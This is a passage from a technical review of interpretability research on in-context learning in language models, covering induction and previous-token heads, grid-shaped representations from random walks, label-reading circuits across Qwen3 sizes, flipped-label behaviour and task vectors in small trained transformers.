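Another version needs two earlier appearances. Neither version's curve fits Llama's accuracy on a 50-word ring or a 25-word grid. Llama's accuracy rises slowly at first and then abruptly starts rising faster, and this change comes later in larger graphs.

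This is good evidence against perfect memorization, but not against copying in general. With 16 words, the formula gives 99.8% after 100 words, while Llama needs about a thousand to reach 90%. One would expect this slower rise from a copying circuit that needs many examples of a transition to outweigh what normally follows "apple" in English. Park and colleagues add that memorization wouldn't explain the geometry, but a copying circuit might.

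### Mixing neighbours' vectors

Andy Arditi gave this explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). If the walk has already included "apple bird", an induction circuit can predict "bird" at the next "apple". The copied answer is valid because every step in the walk is valid.

The circuit's previous-token heads could produce the grid as a side effect. They add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector is then roughly its original vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors:

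$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal N(i)} e_j$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$.

This formula turns the four perpendicular vectors in the earlier example into exactly the square described there. The new vectors for "apple" and "sand" differ by ½(apple − sand + milk − math), which has a squared length of 1. The opposite corners "apple" and "math" have the same neighbours, so the formula adds the same vector to both and their squared distance stays at 2. Arditi applied the formula to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a single round of mixing produced a clear 4×4 grid.

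He then ablated heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Yes |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | No |

Removing random heads left accuracy at about 85%. In the second row, accuracy fell by more than half even though the grid remained, so a clear grid is not enough for good predictions. The third row supports the mixing explanation, as do individual activations. For example, when "math" follows "plane", the vector for "math" tends to lie between the averages for the two words.

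Arditi points out that this doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Averaging over more occurrences can't be the whole reason, because Park and colleagues used only the last 50 tokens at every length.

Repeated mixing may help explain the delay. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) assumes that each layer's attention blends four patterns, directed at earlier copies of the current word, its neighbours, all words, or the attention sink. These patterns account for over 70% of the attention in real models. As the prompt grows, each layer averages over more occurrences, and the vectors for a given word at different positions converge. Each further layer mixes neighbours again, which preserves gradual differences across the graph and removes abrupt ones. In the four-word ring,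 one round of mixing removes a pattern that alternates from word to word (+1, −1, +1, −1) but leaves a pattern that splits the ring in half (+1, +1, −1, −1) unchanged.

On this account, energy falls because of mixing, not because the model optimizes it. Yang and colleagues found that the total energy falls across Llama's layers while the energy in the smoothest patterns rises, as their theory predicts, but they take the attention patterns as given. An induction head also attends to neighbours, so it should contribute to the grid, but Arditi's ablations suggest its contribution isn't necessary.

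### Does the model use the grid?

Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) tests whether the model uses the grid. Ransome found three directions that contained most of the grid across ten walks with the same layout, and deleted them from Llama's residual stream. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing both the heads and the grid directions reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model.

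Park and colleagues had also found a causal effect. When they changed the current word's vector so that its position along the first two principal components matched another word's, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change.

Neither result shows that the model uses the grid as a map. Neighbour mixing would put some of the information that induction heads use for matching into the directions that form the grid, so changing or deleting those directions would also disrupt ordinary copying.

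Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and inference of structure operate in parallel. Their prompts alternated between stretches of a walk over a grid and stretches of a walk over a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the two were mixed evenly, both shapes were visible in Llama's activations, in perpendicular directions. They argue that copying would produce a single blend of the two. But principal components are always perpendicular, and the study doesn't report what neighbour mixing over the combined graph would look like.

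Kowalyshyn and colleagues also moved the final position's residual stream from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. At layer 26, this transferred 86% of the preference for grid neighbours, and the model favoured these neighbours even if the ring prompt had never shown them next to the current word. They take this as evidence that the model does not simply replay transitions it has seen. However, the 1,400-word grid prompt had probably shown nearly all pairs of grid neighbours, so the transplanted activation may just have contained a prediction that the model had already copied from that prompt.

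A cleaner test would leave one connection out of the walk entirely and check whether the model predicts it anyway. A model could do this if it had inferred a grid, but not by copying alone.

### Applying the structure to another task

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use the structure for anything else, using three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

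Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued a walk in their own reply. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in a new reply, they often failed, even with walks of 1,500 words. Their activations represented the graph about equally well in both cases. One simple explanation is induction. When the walk is in the reply, the last token is the current word, so an induction head can match it directly. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens follow the current word, so the model must first retrieve it.

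In the second test, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was generally poor, reaching only about 40% on the 4×4 grid. Even 40% may require little knowledge of the grid. The two-step rule works for only eight words, so the prompt contained six examples, which use 12 of the 16 words. Apart from the query word, three words are left, so a model that guessed among them would be right a third of the time.

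The models had less trouble with the rule. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. But the words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as the model failing to use what it has learned. Neighbour mixing would also produce this difference, because a word's neighbours no longer come just before it in the examples.

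GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which could reason in writing before answering, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so the difficulty was getting a usable layout from the walk.

### What demonstrations change

Demonstrations can improve performance if each is a complete worked problem. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models up to 32 such demonstrations before the actual question. Each contained a walk of 48 to 80 words over a new layout, examples of the two-step rule, and a question with its answer. The demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, and they helped Qwen3 models even when they used graphs of a different shape.

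The demonstrations did not give the model a clearer representation of the graph. The researchers trained a linear probe to map each word's vector to a point, usually in a plane, so that neighbours in the graph were close together. In Qwen3 models, the probe identified neighbours about as well with no demonstrations as with 32, and the normalized energy was also about the same.

With demonstrations in the prompt, the model held this information along different directions in the residual stream. A probe trained with demonstrations failed on activations from prompts without them, and its directions differed more from those of a probe trained without demonstrations as the number of demonstrations grew. The average shift in the activations was also almost perpendicular to the directions that held the graph, but that alone would be weak evidence, since almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular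 in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether later layers use the information by erasing the graph directions from the words in the final walk and comparing the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage from erasing the graph directions was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. In the middle and later layers, attention also shifted from the examples of the rule towards the walk. Demonstrations seem to move the structure to directions that later layers use more.

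However, this may account for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, Qwen3's accuracy fell only slightly. A shuffled walk still lists the available words, so the model can eliminate those the examples have used, and the demonstrations may mainly teach it to do that.

Elimination is less likely to explain the strongest result. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, even though the researchers turned off its reasoning and told it to answer without explanation. It also couldn't succeed just by copying a word from two places away in the walk, because they excluded questions where that would give the right answer.

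In the open models, the grid looks more like a by-product of ordinary copying than a map the model builds to navigate. The grid contains accurate information about the layout, but the model can only partly use it, and does so much more easily to continue the walk than to answer a new kind of question. A long context can thus produce a clear structure in a model's activations without giving the model a corresponding ability to reason about it. GPT-6.1-Terra may do more, but its activations aren't public, so outside researchers can't check whether it uses a grid at all.

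## Which mechanisms small models share

Researchers have found induction heads in two-layer models, and FV heads, readers and several other kinds of head in models with billions of parameters. Model size is only one possible explanation for this difference. A mechanism may never form in a small model, or may form but have little effect on the output. It may form only if the training task is designed to require it. Or a small model may do with one head what a large model does with dozens. Distinguishing these cases matters for research, because a mechanism that forms in a small model under the right training takes much less compute to study there.

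### The labelling circuit from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao looked for the parts of their sentence-labelling circuit in four Qwen3 base models. In each model they removed the upper-layer heads one at a time and measured the change in margin, in nats, with twelve demonstrations. They counted a head as a reader if removing it clearly lowered the margin, and as a brake if removing it clearly raised the margin.

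| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with "foo" and "bar" as labels | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Readers, out of heads tested | 70 of 288 | 48 of 288 | 89 of 640 | 103 of 640 |
| Sum of the readers' effects | −2.1 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −5.9 |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Sum of the brakes' effects | +0.8 | +1.2 | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| Effect of opening the gate when no label repeats | +1.75 | +0.95 | +0.25 | +1.11 |

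The smallest model already has all three parts, but together they make the right label only about 1.4 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 11 times in the largest model. FV heads also exist in a model with 70 million parameters, but they matter more in larger models.

Gao and Gao conclude that larger models spread the lookup over more heads. The reader counts are weak evidence for this, because the two larger models had more than twice as many heads to test, and the share of tested heads that were readers fell from 24% in the smallest model to 16% in the largest. The drop in the strongest reader's effect, from 22% of the margin to 15%, is better evidence.

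The gate shows no trend with model size. In all four models, a single direction perfectly separated prompts with repeated labels from matched prompts without them. Subtracting it on prompts with repeats lowered the margin by 0.7 to 1.35 nats. Opening the gate had a small effect on the 4B model that was not distinguishable from zero, but doubling the dose raised the model's margin by 0.78 nats.

Models with the same number of layers also use heads in the same positions. The 4B and 8B models share their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this comes from initialization, the order of the training data or the task itself.

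Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the circuit forms. OLMo-2 1B is larger than the smallest Qwen3 model, but Gao and Gao report that it never develops readers. They tested six snapshots of its training, the last after 4 trillion tokens, and five snapshots of OLMo-2 7B. Both models already copied repeated labels at the first snapshot. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model learned to withhold a label when none repeated. Only the 7B model came to favour the right label on those prompts, which it did by 630 billion tokens. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance in every snapshot they tested.

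The evidence that OLMo-2 1B has no readers is indirect, because it comes from the model's answers on 30 prompts in which each label occurs only once. Even Qwen3-4B, which has 89 readers, favours the right label by just 0.24 nats on such prompts, because its gate is closed. Removing heads one at a time on prompts with repeated labels would be a better test.

A small model may also lack a mechanism only because the mechanism has not yet emerged in that training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten Pythia training runs at each model size. The same capability appeared at random points in training, though earlier on average in larger models.

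### The same circuit in a model with 3.4 million parameters

To test whether the circuit requires a large model, Gao and Gao trained four-layer models with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three words that shared exactly one hidden class. The labels changed with every prompt, so the models couldn't memorize which label went with which class.

After 40,000 training steps, the models favoured the right label by a margin of about 10 nats, far more than any of the Qwen3 models. They had the same kind of memory, in which each label token also stores the class of its sentence. Swapping what a label token stored changed the margin by 7 to 11 nats. One or two readers in the last layer did the lookup.

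So the task doesn't require a large population of readers. Gao and Gao's explanation is that a single head in the small model can write a strong enough answer, whereas one in Qwen3-4B can't. Qwen3-4B's heads may be weaker because they also have to work on ordinary text, where a strong push towards an earlier label would usually be a mistake. One could test this by training the small model on a mixture of text and labelling prompts, then counting its readers.

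The first small models had no gate. In their training data, copying the matching label was always correct, whether or not labels repeated, so a gate would not have helped. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that whenever no label repeated, copying was wrong and the correct answer was a random label that none of the demonstrations used.

Four of the five new runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they didn't, while the earlier models had margins of 9 to 11 nats in both cases. In one run, pushing the activations towards the "no repeats" side of the gate direction cut the margin on prompts with repeats from 9.1 to 0.7. A random push of the same size cut it only to 7.0. In another run, the opposite push raised the margin on prompts without repeats from 2.0 to 4.0, while a random push lowered it to 0.9. No run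 responded fully to pushes both ways, so the gate direction is probably only part of the signal.

These experiments show that penalizing needless copying is enough to produce a gate in a small model. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have gates for the same reason, which is plausible, but they haven't shown that training on ordinary text also penalizes needless copying. They don't report any brakes in the small models.

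### Labels that contradict their meaning

The best-known difference between small and large models is how they respond to flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class with the labels reversed, such as "negative" for a favourable film review. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that goes by the meaning of the labels stays above 50%, while one that follows the demonstrations falls below.

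The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Google's PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%, while GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of a label emerges with scale, and they counted all the GPT-3 models as small. The largest has about 175 billion parameters, so training probably mattered as well as size.

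Gao and Gao measured the same behaviour in the Qwen3 models. They again split the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows word meaning. The flipped-label margin is the first part minus the second.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped-label margin | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
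| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Summed effect of brakes on word meaning | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Larger models can follow flipped labels without any new component. As models grow, the labels' pretrained meanings and the demonstrations both influence the answer more, but the demonstrations' influence grows faster. This gradual change can look abrupt in a plot of accuracy because an answer changes as soon as the margin between the labels crosses zero.

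Gao and Gao attribute much of the trend to the brakes, heads that suppress the influence of word meaning, whose summed effect rises along with the flipped-label margin. However, the readers' summed effect also rises at every size, and the brakes seem to suppress a fairly constant share of word meaning's influence. With the suppressed part added back, that influence totals 2.8 nats in the smallest model and 6.9 in the largest, and the brakes remove about 60% of it in both. This calculation is rough because the effects of single heads don't simply add up, but it suggests that the brakes strengthen only in proportion to word meaning, and that the growing influence of the demonstrations drives the trend. Amplifying the brakes and the readers separately in the 0.6B model would show which of them makes it follow flipped labels.

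*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that small models match flipped sentiment labels only about half the time. It claims that they never override word meaning, but its measure can't support this. The measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both because the two always differ.

### After instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 percentage points in the 8B model. But the tuned models no longer followed flipped labels often enough for their accuracy on the original labels to fall below 50%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored some of the ability to follow flipped labels,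 even though the training included none. How readily a model overrides word meaning can therefore change considerably at the same size.

The circuit seems to persist after instruction tuning. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the instruction-tuned version. With arbitrary labels, keeping only those heads at the final arrow gave margins at least as high as the full model's. Keeping a random set of the same size lowered the margin by 0.66 to 1.15 nats.

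With meaningful labels, tuning multiplied both parts of the margin by about 2.5. The part that follows the demonstrations rose to 7.30 nats and the part that follows word meaning rose to 6.75. The difference implies a flipped-label margin of 0.55 nats, slightly higher than the base model's 0.35. Relative to its larger margins, the tuned model follows flipped labels a little less, but the effect is much weaker than in PaLM. The heads outside the circuit in the middle layers now reduce the word-meaning part by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 before tuning.

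### Demonstrations against visual expectations

Tests on images extend the comparison to much larger models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. For example, a model will often answer "two" when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has. Sixteen demonstrations with correct answers raised accuracy on such pictures by 27.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15.1 points in the 32B version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 3 points in either model.

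The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the unusual pictures. Shuffling the labels in the demonstrations made little difference to small models, so they may have learned mainly the answer format. But the benefit varies a lot even among models of similar size. Across five model families with roughly 30 billion parameters, accuracy on all pictures rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

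This test is easier than flipped labels because the demonstrations never require the model to give a false answer. They may only clarify that the question is about this particular peacock. They also don't give the model an ability it lacks. When the model had to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, demonstrations helped for some numbers and hurt for others.

Wang and colleagues also examined attention in the 4B and 32B models. After sixteen demonstrations, both models attended less to the parts of the image that represent "peacock" and more to the parts that represent legs. The smaller model benefited less from this shift.

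In a separate test without demonstrations, blocking the parts of the image that favour the usual answer raised the 32B model's counting accuracy by 14.2 points, more than blocking random parts did. Those parts evidently cause some of the errors. It is less certain that demonstrations help by shifting attention away from them. Researchers could test this by keeping the demonstrations in the prompt but holding attention to the image at the values it has without them.

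### Inferring a task in a small model

Small models can also do more than copy if their training requires it. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two attention layers and a small classifier on prompts that gave four labeled items and then a fifth to label. Each of the three tasks had its own random assignment of labels to items. The fifth item was never among the first four, so the model had to infer the task from the examples and recall the label from its weights.

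Accuracy rose in three steps, and a different circuit formed at each one:

1. **30% to 40%.** Both layers attend only to the new item. The model knows which labels the item has in the three tasks, but has to guess among them.
2. **About 75%.** The first layer also attends to the labels in the prompt, but the model ignores which items they belong to.
3. **100%.** The first layer joins each item to its label, as a previous-token head would, and the second layer attends to the joined pairs.

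The labels alone can help by ruling out answers. Suppose there are only two tasks and $K$ items, and no two items have the same label within a task. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the prompt, it belongs to a different item, so the other must be right. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. If the model guesses the rest of the time, its accuracy is

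$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. When the researchers restricted models to the circuit from the middle step, their accuracy matched this formula closely.

That circuit also works when the labels are shuffled among the examples. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why large models often do well with randomly labelled demonstrations. Their evidence from GPT2-XL, a larger model, is weak because they only averaged attention over all the heads in each layer. When the small model had two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy disappeared, although circuits still formed abruptly inside it. This result is more useful for understanding large models because it shows that a smooth learning curve doesn't mean the mechanisms behind it developed smoothly.

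### Task vectors in small models

Something very similar to a function vector can form in a two-layer transformer. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained such models on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned to recognize which chain had produced the prompt. With more, it formed an induction head that estimated the transition probabilities from the prompt. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, longer training eventually replaced the induction head's method with recognition.

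To recognize a chain, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda$. The second layer then averages these vectors over the prompt:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The first layer attends to the previous state, as in the induction circuit, but the second layer averages over the whole prompt instead of finding a match. The final MLP combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues moved $\varphi_n$ from a prompt generated by one chain into a prompt generated by another, the model predicted according to the first chain.

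Around the 94-chain boundary, the outcome depends on which circuit forms faster. Slowing the induction circuit's learning without changing the architecture roughly doubled the number of chains at which it took over. A small model with enough capacity for an induction head may still lack one because another solution formed first.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that one small model can handle both tasks it saw in training and new ones. For familiar tasks, its residual stream contains a weighted mixture of task vectors, and the weights closely track the Bayesian probability of each task. Changing the weights changes the predictions accordingly. For new tasks, the model uses a set of directions nearly perpendicular to those task vectors. In the Markov-chain experiment, erasing those directions removed almost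 all the benefit of context on new tasks but only 2% of it on familiar ones.

The model developed the ability to handle new tasks only when it was trained on many tasks. Making the model up to 16 times as wide delayed this change, presumably because a wider model can memorize more tasks. Adding tasks while keeping the amount of data for each one fixed didn't produce the change in the range tested. The change therefore depended on the amount of data per task rather than the model's capacity.

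Yan and colleagues saw similar geometry in most of 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on the correct persona, out of three, rose from 0.33 to 0.95 as the prompt grew to 128 statements by that persona. The researchers didn't intervene on the pretrained models, so it isn't clear that those models use the vectors in the same way.

Task vectors in small models can also be fragile. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer model to infer linear functions from examples. When they took a vector from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt without them, the model's error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. But this worked only with particular prompt formats, and they found no sign of a task vector with the format Hendel and colleagues used with language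 models. In deeper models, the task information seemed to spread across layers. Adding a training objective for performing the task from the vector alone made the vector much stronger.

### The largest models

Head-level evidence exists for some mechanisms in open models above 30 billion parameters. Researchers have built function vectors from attention heads in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, ablated symbolic induction heads in Llama-3.1-70B, and tracked retrieval heads through the training of an 80-billion-parameter model. Gao and Gao tested the labelling circuit only in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The vision study includes models with up to 235 billion, but its attention measurements stop at 32 billion and concern image tokens rather than particular heads.

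In 2022, Olsson and colleagues scored attention heads in a 13-billion-parameter model built by Anthropic, a leading laboratory. Outside researchers can't run such tests on today's closed models.

Few studies have looked for the smallest model that has a given mechanism, so the sizes below are upper limits.

| Mechanism | Smallest model in which it was shown | What changes with size | Strength of evidence |
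|---|---|---|---|
| Literal induction heads | Two layers, attention only | Matter less than FV heads for few-shot accuracy | Strong |
| Retrieval heads | 0.6B | No clear trend in their share of heads | Good from 6B up; only counts at 0.6B |
| Concept induction heads | 1B | Unknown | Moderate; ablations mainly at 7B to 8B |
| FV heads | 70M | Matter more for few-shot accuracy | Strong up to 7B |
| Task vectors | Two layers, trained on Markov chains | May spread across layers in deeper models | Strong in small models; the link to FV heads is looser |
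| Symbol abstraction heads | Smallest GPT-2 architecture, trained on the task | Larger models add symbolic induction heads | Good, but small models can use other circuits |
| Label memory and readers | 3.4M trained on the task; 0.6B trained on text | One or two readers become dozens | Strong up to 4B; one model family across sizes |
| Gate | 3.4M if training penalizes needless copying; 0.6B trained on text | No clear trend | Good in Qwen3; partial in other families |
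| Brakes | 0.6B | Hold down word meaning more strongly | Good that they exist; weak that they cause the flipped-label trend |
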